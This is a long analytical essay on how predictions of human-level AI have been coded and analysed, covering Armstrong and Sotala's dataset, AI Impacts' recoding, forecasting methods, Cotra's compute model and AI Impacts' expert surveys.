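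The mean rises by 21 years, but a few outliers could again account for the whole increase. In a list of 65 dates, moving three from 2507 to 3000 would raise the mean by nearly 23 years. AI Impacts calls the means "fairly meaningless".

The medians describe overlapping but different groups of statements, because a statement with only one of the two years counts towards only one median. They therefore don't show that the typical predictor expected AI between 2033 and 2037.

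An invented example shows the problem. In 2015, five people make these predictions:

- about 2030
- about 2045
- by 2040
- by 2060
- not by 2050

Four of the statements have a minPY (2030, 2040, 2045 and 2060), with a median of 2042.5. Three have a maxIY (2030, 2045 and 2050), with a median of 2045. The median maxIY is later than the median minPY, even though maxIY is supposed to come first and no individual statement has the two in the wrong order.

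The researcher can include all five people by filling in the missing limits. A statement with no minPY gets an upper limit later than every date on the list. A statement with no maxIY gets a lower limit of 2015, the year it was made, since none of the five people thinks AI already exists. The upper limits are then 2030, 2040, 2045, 2060 and "later", with a median of 2045. The lower limits are 2015, 2015, 2030, 2045 and 2050, with a median of 2030. The median tipping year of the five people must therefore lie between 2030 and 2045. This interval is wide, but it fairly reflects the statements.

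Statisticians call such data interval-censored. It also occurs in medical trials, where a doctor may know only that a disease returned between two check-ups. There are standard methods for estimating a distribution from interval-censored data, but neither Armstrong nor AI Impacts reports using them.

### Why the minPY curve is an upper bound

AI Impacts also plotted the cumulative distribution of the minPY dates and described the curve as an upper bound on when people expect AI to become more likely than not.

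A minPY depends on which year the person happened to be discussing. AI Impacts gives the example of a person who thinks AI is more likely than not to exist by 2020. If an interviewer asks whether AI will exist in 2060, the person says yes, and the dataset records a minPY of 2060, which is 40 years too late. A minPY can't be too early if the coder has understood the statement, because someone who says AI will exist by 2060 must think it more likely than not by then.

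Every recorded year is therefore either correct or too late, so replacing each minPY with the person's actual tipping year would move some points to the left and none to the right. "Upper bound" refers to the dates, which are the latest the statements allow. The plotted curve is at or below the true one, because in any given year it may leave out some people who already expect AI.

This argument covers only people whose statements have a minPY. A sceptic who says "not by 2080" has none, so doesn't appear on the curve. If enough such people were added at their true tipping years, the curve for the whole group could lie to the right of the one AI Impacts drew. The curve is therefore a reliable upper bound for the people on it, but may not be one for everyone who made a prediction.

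### What the machine has to do

Even a clear date is useful only if the coder knows what event was predicted. Turing predicted a machine that could pass for human during five minutes of questions. Simon predicted machines that could do any work a person can do. In 1965 Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine", defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. A list that puts all three dates in one column treats them as estimates of the same event.

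Armstrong left such dates unadjusted because the list held roughly as many predictions of machines below human level as above it, and few of either. A date for partial AI is probably too early for human-level AI, and a date for superintelligence is probably too late, so the errors should partly cancel. This works only if the errors are similar in size as well as number. If five predictors mean machines that would come ten years before human-level AI, and another five mean machines that would come two years after it, their dates are too early by a net total of 40 years. Across 95 predictions, this makes the mean less than half a year too early.

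Armstrong's shortcut seems harmless for the headline figure but is riskier when researchers compare groups. If predictors in one decade mostly meant partial AI and those in another mostly meant superintelligence, their dates would differ even if both groups expected human-level AI at the same time. Recording the target in a separate column would let researchers repeat each comparison without the doubtful cases, although there are so few predictions that some groups would have almost none left.

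A prediction's target may be unclear even when it has a familiar name. Armstrong and Sotala cite Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as one that needs no conversion, but a Turing test can last five minutes or five hours, and the examiner can set the pass mark at 30 per cent or much higher. Two people who agree on when a computer will pass the Turing test may therefore expect quite different machines.

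Simon's prediction is hard to classify because he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. In economics, people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better. If a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at accounting and twice as productive at gardening, the person has a comparative advantage in gardening and may still be worth employing as a gardener. Simon also distinguished what machines would be capable of "technologically" from what people would do "economically". His passage could therefore mean that machines would be able to do every human job by 1980, which would be human-level AI by most definitions. It could also be a looser claim about automation in offices and factories, and a coder can't tell which he meant from the words "within twenty years".

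### Conditions and hedges

Predictors also attach conditions to their dates, and recording only a year omits them. Good's 1959 guess of 20 years applied only "if it is done during the next 100 years", which he considered "odds on" (more likely than not). 1979 is therefore his central date only on the assumption that somebody succeeds by 2059.

The condition can change the coding considerably. Suppose that by "odds on" Good meant a 60 per cent chance of success within the century. If success did come within the century, he gave it an even chance of coming by 1979, so his overall probability for 1979 was 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. He would then have thought that the machine would probably not exist by the date he named. If his range from 1972 to 1989 covered the middle two thirds of the possibilities, there was a five-sixths chance of success by 1989, again assuming success within the century.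 His overall probability for 1989 was 0.6 × 5/6, or 50 per cent. On these assumptions, his tipping year was 1989, ten years after the date a coder would probably write down.

The numbers are guesses, since Good didn't say how likely "odds on" was or how much his range covered. But if someone gives a date on the condition that AI happens at all, and isn't sure that it will, their tipping year is certainly later than the date suggests.

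In 1961 Marvin Minsky wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". "May" expresses a possibility, so a strict coder using AI Impacts' definitions would record nothing. Minsky also described himself as very optimistic, so a more generous coder would record a deadline, and would then have to decide when "our lifetime" ends. He was 33, so someone guessing in 1961 might have chosen a date around 2000, but Minsky lived until 2016.

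In 1967 Minsky was more confident and wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 years, the deadline is 1992, and if it is 30 years, the deadline is 1997. If the phrase means a range, the midpoint is 1979 or 1982. The sentence therefore gives four possible dates, even without considering what "substantially" means.

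### Checking the coding

When a task involves this much judgement, researchers usually ask at least two people to do it independently and then measure how far they agree. Neither Armstrong and Sotala nor AI Impacts reports such a check.

Armstrong tried to encourage others to date the predictions independently. He released a version of the data without his dates and asked anyone producing their own to choose their criteria in advance and publish the results whether or not they resembled his. Choosing criteria first prevents coders from adjusting them after seeing which ones produce an interesting pattern, and publishing either way ensures that the surprising results aren't the only ones available. But no independent set of dates following his rules seems to have appeared.

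AI Impacts' recoding can't show how much coders disagree, because it changed both the rules and the coders. If Armstrong gave a statement a date of 2065 and AI Impacts gave it a minPY of 2115, the gap could come from the midpoint rule or from a disagreement about what the predictor meant. Measuring disagreement between coders requires them to follow the same rules.

A proper check would start with two coders who can't see each other's dates or, ideally, the predictor's name. Armstrong and Sotala recommend something similar for judging the quality of non-experts' predictions, where a famous name might make a weak argument look better. A coder who knows a statement comes from a well-known optimist may be more likely to read "within forty years" as twenty. The coders also shouldn't know which hypothesis the data will test, because someone expecting a cluster at 15 to 25 years could help create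 it by choosing the range reading more often.

For choices between categories, such as range or end date, a common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of statements on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Suppose two coders classify 40 ambiguous deadlines. Each calls 23 of them ranges and 17 end dates, and they agree on 30, or 75 per cent. They would agree on about 51 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49. This means their agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

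Agreement on the years themselves is better measured by the median gap between the two coders' dates, along with the share of statements on which they differ by more than a decade. A correlation would be misleading, because if both coders give one statement the year 3012, that point alone can produce a high correlation however much they disagree about the rest.

Some statements will remain ambiguous even when both coders are careful, and researchers can publish the results under each reading. Suppose five predictions put AI in 10 years, in 20 years, within 30 years, within 40 years and in 60 years. If the researchers treat the two "within" predictions as ranges and use their midpoints, the times to AI are 10, 20, 15, 20 and 60 years, and the median is 20. If they treat them as end dates, the median is 30. When a finding depends on how the coder understood "within", readers should know which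 reading it holds under.

A codebook defines each column and permitted entry in a dataset, so that analysts don't have to guess what the coder meant. It is the remedy for the kind of misreading behind the 2012 paper's claim about experts. A second coder wouldn't have prevented that misreading, because two coders can agree on every entry in a column while an analyst misinterprets its heading.

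## Classifying predictions by how they were reached

Armstrong and Sotala sorted predictions by method as well as by date, because readers can check some methods but not others. If two people both predict human-level AI by 2030, one by extending a graph of computer speeds and the other on a hunch, a reader can check only the graph. Armstrong and Sotala found much more variety in people's methods than in their conclusions.

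### The six methods

A causal model predicts what the facts of a situation will cause. Physicists use one to calculate where a ball will land from its speed and direction. An example from AI is the "Law of Time and Chaos" in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil proposed it to explain the pace of change in the universe, living things and technology, and used it to estimate when the Singularity, an explosion of technological growth, would come. Readers can check each link in a causal model separately and ask a specialist about it.

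A non-causal model extends a past trend without explaining it. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power that Gordon Moore described in 1965. Readers can check whether past and later figures fit the trend, but they can't tell from the trend when it will end.

Someone who takes the outside view collects similar cases and infers that the next one will go the same way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did this in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that work on AI had repeatedly gone from early success to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and expected the optimism of 1965 to fade too. A reader can check whether the earlier cases went that way, whether Dreyfus left any out, and whether the new case belongs with them. Armstrong and colleagues note that people who use this method rarely justify grouping the cases together.

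Philosophical arguments reason from concepts, as Lucas did when he argued from Gödel's theorem that AI is impossible. The most useful check is to look for unstated premises. Armstrong and Sotala found that Lucas's argument relies on the unstated assumption that a real program on a real machine is less like a human being than like an idealised system that can prove everything provable. People who disagree about Lucas's conclusion can argue about that assumption instead.

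Expert authority covers predictions that rest on an expert's judgement without further argument. Armstrong and Sotala cite I. J. Good's 1962 forecast as one based simply on his feelings. The category also seems to cover non-experts who relied on experts, which is probably why it includes Darrach, the *Life* journalist. The 2012 paper's mistaken claim about experts came from treating this category as a list of experts. Readers can assess such a prediction only by looking at the person's earlier predictions and whether other experts agree.

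Non-expert authority covers the unsupported opinions of journalists, novelists, chief executives, and physicists or historians speaking outside their fields. Armstrong's own forecast of 2207, which he based on a feeling, belongs in this category. These predictions give readers almost nothing to check. A non-expert can still build a good model, in which case readers should judge the model.

The spreadsheet has two more labels, as AI Impacts noted in its 2016 correction. "Restatement" presumably marks a date repeated from an earlier source, as when a magazine article quotes Kurzweil's prediction of 2029. The repetition adds no evidence, so it helps to trace the date back to the original. "Unclear" presumably means that the coder couldn't tell how the predictor reached the date.

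In the 2014 article, Armstrong and colleagues kept the six methods but replaced "authority" with "judgement". The 2012 paper refers to the predictor's status, which readers have to trust, whereas the 2014 article points out that most experts' arguments have gaps, which the experts fill using their judgement. On that view, almost every prediction involves judgement, including those that come with a model.

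### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil's forecast for AI combines several methods. He extrapolated Moore's law, which is a non-causal model. He took the outside view when he grouped Moore's law with similar trends in disk size and network capacity, and then grouped computing with biological evolution. His Law of Time and Chaos is a causal model. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that the main evidence for that law was Kurzweil's own expertise.

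The 2014 article treats Kurzweil as an expert for one part of his argument and a non-expert for another. It considers him an expert on AI because he had worked on voice and text recognition. But his law also covers cosmology and evolutionary biology, where he had no similar background, and the article reports finding no cosmologist or evolutionary biologist who endorsed it. The article also identifies indirect philosophical arguments in the book's fictional conversations with Molly, a woman from the future.

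| Method | Listed in 2012 | Listed in the 2014 heading | Found in the 2014 discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-causal model | yes | yes | yes |
| Outside view | yes | no | yes |
| Philosophical argument | no | yes, indirect | yes |
| Expert judgement | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-expert judgement | no | no | yes |

All six methods appear somewhere, and even within one article the heading and discussion don't quite match. Several labels for Kurzweil are defensible, so two careful coders who each had to choose one could easily disagree.

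A single label also hides which parts of an argument depend on each other. Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's general law was "almost certainly in error" but found the computing trend well supported. Someone who rejected the law might discard the whole forecast if the spreadsheet recorded only "causal model", while a reader who saw only "non-causal model" might accept the forecast without noticing the claims about evolution.

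Answering yes or no for each method avoids this. The coder doesn't have to decide which method matters most, and an analyst can compare all the predictions that use a trend with all those that don't. The original spreadsheet could hold such answers, because each of its eight labels had a separate column. Armstrong and Sotala said their scheme was meant to clarify predictions, and that others could adapt or discard it where it didn't fit.

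### The missing premise in hardware forecasts

Many predictors have argued that AI will arrive when computers match some measure of the brain. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used operations per second, and others have counted neurons or synapses. The argument usually has two stated premises:

1. The brain performs a certain number of operations per second.
2. Computers will reach that number by a certain year.

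These premises support a prediction of when powerful computers will exist. Predicting when AI will arrive requires a third premise, that once the hardware exists, people can build AI on it without any fundamentally new idea. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictors often leave this premise out.

They explained the problem by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". Grind is steady work that brings results if people put in enough time and money. Insight is a new and unexpected idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. For example, video games often come out late, but their announced release dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Project managers can also estimate a project's length quite well, as long as they aren't directly involved in it.

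Insight is much harder to predict. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove it. They know what they have to prove, whereas someone who thinks AI needs a new idea usually can't say what the idea is.

Steady work is easier to forecast than a single insight because the delays and early finishes of many independent steps mostly cancel. Suppose one project needs 100 small, independent steps that take 0.2 years each on average, and another needs a single insight that takes 20 years on average. Both projects take 20 years on average. If the standard deviation of each waiting time, a measure of its spread, equals its average, then the standard deviation is 2 years for the first project and 20 years for the second.

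The insight might come sooner if several ideas could each lead to AI. With four independent routes, the average wait for the first success would fall from 20 years to 5. But Armstrong and Sotala warned that a forecaster would need good reason to assume that such routes exist.

Errors in the stated premises often matter less than the missing premise. If computers are 1,000 times slower than the brain and double in speed every two years, they will catch up in about 20 years. If the brain is ten times faster than the forecaster thought, that adds less than seven years. A missing insight could add a decade or a century, and the forecaster can't tell which from the hardware trend.

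Armstrong and Sotala thought readers should accept a forecast based on steady work only if its author makes a good case that steady work is enough. They didn't conclude that such forecasts are better. They considered whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer) one of the few proposals with a convincing case for this. The 2014 article adds that the distinction between steady work and insight is one of degree, so a project may need a lot of steady work and a few modest insights.

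### Testing a trend against alternative histories

A forecaster can test a causal model by questioning its assumptions, but a trend has few stated assumptions. In the August 2012 LessWrong post *Non-causal models*, Armstrong proposed a counterfactual resiliency test, which involves checking whether a model would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently.

The test has two versions. In one, the tester imagines a history with a different past trend but the same real outcome, so the model would give a different prediction for the same event. In the other, the tester keeps the trend and changes the outcome, so the model would give the same prediction for a different event. If either history is plausible, the model must have left out something important.

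Armstrong applied the test to the economist Robin Hanson's model of economic growth. Hanson treated the development of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of jumps in the growth rate. He used their timing to predict that another jump would come about three centuries after the industrial revolution, and that the economy would then double every one or two weeks. He thought only AI or brain emulations could make such growth possible.

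One can easily imagine the earlier jumps happening at different dates. A different climate could have kept people hunting for much longer, and better crops and more domesticable animals could have led them to farm sooner. The ancient Greeks might have started an industrial revolution. Any of these changes would alter the model's prediction, though none is obviously related to how hard it is to emulate a brain.

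Armstrong also suggested that if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice for scanning, and emulations might have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s. The dates of farming and industry could have stayed the same, so Hanson's model would still have predicted a much later arrival. Armstrong concluded that the model failed the test.

Armstrong found it harder to imagine a change to history that would have ended Moore's law. He considered Intel going bankrupt early, silicon being scarce, and nobody discovering photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. None of these would clearly have stopped the trend, which in reality had already survived several changes of technology. The trend did seem to depend on a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe, assumptions that users of Moore's law rarely state.

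Readers of the post challenged some of the alternative histories. One argued that the Greeks had steam engines, philosophers and mathematicians but still had no industrial revolution, so these can't have been the critical ingredients. Another pointed out that people in at least seven places took up farming independently within a few thousand years, after a very long period of hunting and gathering. If these shifts had a common cause, such as the end of the last ice age, the date farming began was less accidental than Armstrong assumed, which would make Hanson's model more plausible.

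A more basic weakness is that a poorly understood trend can pass the test simply because the tester doesn't know what to change. Armstrong found Moore's law hard to break partly because nobody knows exactly what causes it. He admitted that some trivial change might have derailed it, but he couldn't say which. The 2012 paper sensibly claims less for the test than the original post does, using it to find points of disagreement instead of to reject models.

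Even a robust trend supports only forecasts of the same quantity. If Moore's law is robust, predictions about computer speeds are more credible, but anyone who uses those speeds to predict when human-level AI will arrive still has to show that no new insight is needed.

### Whether the method affects the date or the accuracy

In the original dataset, 62 of the 95 timeline predictions are labelled "expert authority". Of these, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as do 13 (39 per cent) of the 33 predictions without the label. In these data, giving an argument beyond expert judgement makes no obvious difference to the predicted date.

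The sample is too small to rule out a real difference. Even if all 95 predictions were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 15 percentage points in one direction to 26 in the other. The 33 predictions without the label also include both experts' model-based predictions and journalists' opinions, so two real differences could cancel out.

AI Impacts suggested that whether people give reasons on a particular occasion may be fairly random. Grace found five people who appear more than once in the data, and each has at least one prediction with the label and at least one without it. Kurzweil's date, for example, doesn't change much whether or not he mentions computer hardware. The label may therefore reflect how much someone chose to write rather than a difference in their reasoning.

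Comparing the other methods is harder still. If each of those 33 predictions had just one of the seven remaining labels, each label would have fewer than five predictions on average. Armstrong and colleagues report that the predicted years, excluding those after 2100, have a standard deviation of 26 years. With that much spread, the average dates for two groups of five would have to differ by nearly 40 years to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A ten-year difference between trend-based and philosophical predictions would be interesting, but researchers couldn't reliably detect it with this dataset.

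There is even less evidence on accuracy. The 15 failed predictions average about two for each of the eight labels. The case studies in the 2014 article are more detailed but cover only five famous examples. In two of them, people used the outside view and got opposite results, and their choice of comparison mattered more than the method. The organisers of the Dartmouth conference seem to have reasoned that AI resembled problems they had already solved, and they were far too optimistic. Dreyfus compared AI with earlier disappointments and was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade, although he underestimated what digital computers could eventually do.

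Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that predictions from models are better than those from expert intuition alone. They relied partly on psychological research in which simple formulas, often designed by experts, predicted better than the experts themselves. They also relied on Kurzweil's record. Volunteers rated many of his predictions for 2009 as correct, but he judged his own record far more generously than the volunteers did, so Armstrong and colleagues trusted his model more than his judgement.

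This only weakly supports preferring models of AI timelines. In many fields, researchers can improve a formula by comparing its predictions with what happened, but nobody has been able to do that for the arrival of human-level AI. Michie's survey is also a counterexample. It asked only for judgement, yet MIRI thought the respondents "did pretty well" because their most common answer was "more than 50 years".

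### Models and judgements in recent forecasts

Recent reviewers often use two classes instead of six. In its 2024 review of AI timelines, the research group Convergence Analysis called a prediction model-based if it was the direct output of an explicit quantitative model. It called other individual forecasts judgement-based, even if a model had partly informed them. By this definition, personal medians such as those Eli Lifland lists up to 2026 are judgement-based unless the forecaster took them directly from a model.

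One of the review's main examples is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra made six estimates of how much computation developers would need to train such a system, each based on a comparison with biology, and gave each estimate a probability.

| Basis of the estimate | Arithmetic operations needed for training | Probability |
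|---|---|---|
| Computation over a human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback over years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Model with about as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Computation over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra next projected how fast better algorithms would reduce these requirements and how much computation developers could afford each year. Comparing the two gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052.

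Cotra chose the probabilities by judgement, but the calculation is explicit, so readers can see her choices and replace them. According to Convergence Analysis, the blogger Scott Alexander found that doing so often changes the result less than one might expect. Even with much slower growth in spending and slower progress in algorithms, four of the six comparisons, each used alone, still give a median between 2030 and 2070. As in the earlier hardware forecasts, growth is exponential, so a large difference in required computation changes the date by relatively few years.

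Cotra's model also needs the premise that earlier hardware forecasters often left out. The modern form of that premise is the scaling hypothesis, the claim that neural networks will become arbitrarily powerful mainly through more computation. People who reject it often give later dates because they expect AI to need a new approach. If they are right, changing the model's six probabilities won't fix its estimate.

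Cotra's own view shows why a collector should record models and judgements separately. In 2020 her personal timeline was close to the model's median of 2052. By 2022 she gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040. A collector who combined the model's median and her 2040 estimate under her name would have to choose between them, or treat them as two opinions she held at once.

Researchers can also apply both methods to the same people's views. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a tournament for superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. When asked directly, they gave a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. When researchers put some of the superforecasters' estimates into Cotra's model, it gave a 3 per cent chance that developers would have enough computation for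 transformative AI by 2030. These figures are for different events, so they don't have to match, but both are very low.

A model's output may not represent anyone's opinion. In 2023 the research organisation Epoch released its Direct Approach model, which estimates the computation needed for transformative AI from trends in how neural networks improve with scale. Convergence Analysis gives the model's median as 2033, while *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* gives 2036 for the default settings. The latter explains that those settings extrapolate past trends and don't represent the overall view of Epoch's staff. A dataset that listed either year as Epoch's prediction might therefore contain a date that nobody at Epoch believed.

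## How far ahead predictors place human-level AI

In the edited dataset, AI Impacts reports a median minPY of 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for those made since. The later group's median is 18 years later, but its predictions were also made later. The predicted time to human-level AI, counted from the year of each prediction, is about the same for both groups.

Calendar years are useful to someone planning for the 2040s, but checking whether people keep postponing AI requires the times to AI. Calendar-year data also combine predictions made in different eras. AI Impacts warns that its cumulative graph of all the minPY dates is hard to interpret because the number of predictions varied widely over time, and it graphs predictions since 2000 separately.

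On either scale, medians and cumulative curves are more useful than means because a few far-off predictions hardly affect them. A cumulative curve also doesn't group values into ranges, as a bar chart does, so nobody has to choose where each range starts. Armstrong and Sotala used bar charts, and the choice of range affects their best-known pattern.

### The cluster at about twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions (36 per cent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. In their abstract, they give the range as 15 to 25 years and describe such predictions as the most common. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong added that without the twelve predictions for more than 75 years ahead, the share rises to 40 per cent and half of the predictions fall between 15 and 30 years. Beyond this cluster, the number of predictions gradually falls, apart from a slight rise at 50 years.

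The usual explanation for predictions of "twenty years" is that the predictor gets credit for working on something important and will have retired before anyone can prove the prediction wrong. This cynical motive would produce a cluster at about twenty years, but so would several less interesting causes.

Armstrong also settled on the range after seeing the data. His August 2012 post set out to test the stereotype that any new technology is 20 to 30 years away. The chart didn't fit that very well, and he remarked that 15 to 25 years would fit better. The November paper then tested 15 to 25 years as the "folk theorem" and reported evidence for it. The change may have been innocent, but a range chosen because it contains the most predictions will always look popular. A fair test of the new range would need predictions that Armstrong hadn't already plotted.

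The edges of the range also affect how many predictions it includes, because people favor multiples of five. Suppose that beliefs are evenly spread and that everyone rounds to the nearest five years. The range from 16 to 25 then includes the answers 20 and 25, which come from people whose beliefs lie between 17.5 and 27.5 years. Starting the range at 15 adds everyone between 12.5 and 17.5 years, which increases the number of people by half. Neither the post nor the paper gives the number of predictions at exactly 15 years.

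Armstrong and Sotala give no baseline for judging whether 36 per cent is a high share. The 34 predictions are far more than the 11 or so that would fall in any ten-year range if the 83 predictions within 75 years were evenly spread, but there is no reason to expect an even spread.

A lognormal distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then tapers slowly, is more realistic. If half of all predictions fall within 25 years (a guess) and one in eight falls beyond 75 years (as in the data), a lognormal curve would put about 19 of 95 predictions 16 to 25 years ahead. Chance would rarely add more than eight to that, so the actual 34 still looks like too many.

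Coarse rounding could explain part of the excess. Suppose people answer only 10, 20, 50 or 100 years, whichever is proportionally closest to what they believe. Everyone who believes it will take between about 14 and 32 years would then say 20, and the same curve would give about 30 predictions in the range. It would also give about 25 predictions of exactly 50 years. The real predictions show only a slight rise there, so the predictors can't all have rounded this coarsely. If half of them did, the range would contain about 25 predictions.

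People also round calendar years. Anyone who named 2030 between 2005 and 2014 was predicting AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and 2030 is also the median of Armstrong's dates, so a preference for that year could be mistaken for a preference for a certain distance. One reader of the post redrew Armstrong's scatter plot with diagonal lines marking the calendar dates, and saw an early group expecting AI by about 2000, a large group between 2015 and 2063 that favoured the 2020s and 2030s, a small group from about 2080 to 2110, and four people who said 2200. Another reader reasonably objected that clusters found in so few points are unlikely to be reproducible. Comparing predictions from different decades would help separate the two explanations, since someone who named 2030 in 1990 was predicting AI 40 years ahead.

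Armstrong's coding may have contributed too, because reading "within forty years" as a range turns it into a prediction of 20 years.

### Chance and the missing test

One reader of the post argued that the differences Armstrong had noted between experts and amateurs were well within random variation, and was more than 95 per cent confident that a formal test would find no significant difference. Armstrong's comparison used the misread column, so the groups weren't actually experts and amateurs. Another reader thought the rise at 50 years was consistent with chance, and said they usually drew error bars equal to the square root of the count. By that rule, a count of four predictions has an error of two either way, and the cluster of 34 has an error of about six. Chance could easily create or remove the small rise, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole cluster.

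Armstrong agreed with the first reader. He had not run a formal test because, with so little data and so many potential biases, it would only give "a spurious feeling of certainty".

He was right that a significance test measures only chance, and here the way people collected and coded the statements is probably a bigger problem. But a test would have required him to choose a comparison distribution, which the claim about the cluster lacks. Leaving out the test didn't prevent overconfidence, either. The body of the 2012 paper calls the count for the supposed experts "weak evidence" that they prefer this range, but the conclusion omits "weak" and describes them as "systematically preferring" it.

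The dataset probably contains more predictions of around twenty years ahead than a smooth spread would produce, but it gives little reason to think that people chose that distance to protect their reputations. AI Impacts also found only weak evidence that people predict a fixed number of years ahead for personal benefit.

### Predictions before and after 2000

If people always predicted that AI was the same number of years away, the predicted time to AI should be unrelated to the year of the prediction. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the two in the minPY data, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Later predictors tended to put AI slightly further away, but the year of the prediction accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in predicted time to AI.

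AI Impacts' groups add up to 59 predictions, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.37, even if all the predictions are independent. The data therefore can't rule out a moderate upward trend. Correlations are also sensitive to outliers, so one later prediction of a very distant date could produce a correlation of this size by itself. Ranking the predictions from nearest to furthest before calculating the correlation would avoid that problem.

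AI Impacts also split the predictions at 2000 and compared the shares of earlier and later predictors who expected human-level AI within a given number of years. The shares are similar whatever the number of years, differing by at most about 15 percentage points. AI Impacts says a gap this large is "fairly likely by chance", citing its own unpublished calculations.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard method for this comparison, uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. AI Impacts counted 18 predictions before 2000 and 41 from 2000 onwards. Two samples of these sizes from the same distribution would show a gap of 15 points or more roughly nine times in ten, so the result gives no sign of a change. But the gap would have to reach about 38 points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so people's expectations could have changed a good deal between the two periods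 without the test detecting it.

The two periods are also close together. AI Impacts points out that people made most of the predictions within twenty years of one another, so their similarity isn't surprising. The comparison is mostly between the 1990s and the following decade or so, and it provides little evidence about whether the gap stayed constant over the collection's sixty years.

### The six early predictions

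The best evidence of a change comes from the six predictions made before 1980, all of which put AI nearer than the overall median of 30 years. The 1.6 per cent chance of this comes from multiplying six even chances together:

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

This calculation assumes that the six predictions were independent, like six coin tosses. But early AI scientists knew each other and shared much of their optimism. If their six predictions amounted to only three independent opinions, the chance would be 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

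The figure also covers only the case where all six fall below the median. If all six had been above it, someone would have reported that early predictors were unusually cautious. The chance that all six fall on the same side is 2/64, or about 3 per cent.

AI Impacts says it chose 2000 as a dividing line without conscious attention to the data, but it doesn't say the same about 1980. If someone chose 1980 after noticing a run of low points before it, the calculation makes the run look more surprising than it was.

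Early predictors who published dates were probably more optimistic than later ones, though the 1.6 per cent figure overstates the case. This doesn't show that the whole field was optimistic, because people who thought AI impossible gave no dates, and Michie's survey in the 1970s found that respondents expected AI to take longer.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

It is an old joke in the field that AI is always twenty years away, and ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) is among the recent articles to repeat it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls this pattern "moving horizon" bias and notes that the evidence for it comes from a limited dataset.

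Testing the claim requires answers to the same question in different years. Suppose people in 2000 expect AI in 2020, so the time to AI, *H*, is 20 years. If the joke is right, people in 2010 will say 2030, and *H* will still be 20. If they still say 2020, *H* will have fallen to 10, a drop of one year per year. If they say 2015, *H* will have fallen to 5. A drop of more than one year per year means the expected date has moved earlier.

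It can be reasonable to keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away as time passes. If someone thinks AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, they expect an even chance of AI within 20 years. If ten years pass without AI and they learn nothing else, the chance for each coming year is still 3.4 per cent, so the even-odds date is again 20 years away. AI Impacts makes the same general point that some reasonable prior distributions look the same after time has passed.

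With other starting beliefs, the predicted date moves later, but by less than the time that has passed. Someone who thought in 2000 that human-level AI was equally likely to arrive at any time up to 2060 would have had a median date of 2030. If it had not arrived by 2020, the remaining range would be 2020 to 2060, and the median would be 2040. The time left until the median date would have shrunk from 30 years to 20, or by half a year for each year that passed.

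In both cases, the passing of time without AI moves the expected date later or leaves the gap unchanged, but never moves the date earlier. If *H* falls by more than one year per year, either people have learned something that made AI seem closer or the people answering have changed.

### AI Impacts' surveys from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI four times, and these surveys suit this test much better than the old predictions. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

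The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a more demanding standard than "comparable to a human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider when HLMI would be feasible, not when people would adopt it. Another group was asked about full automation of labour, when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

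*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the first three sets of results. The figures for the last survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, come second-hand from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Years ahead | Even odds of full automation | Years ahead |
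|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

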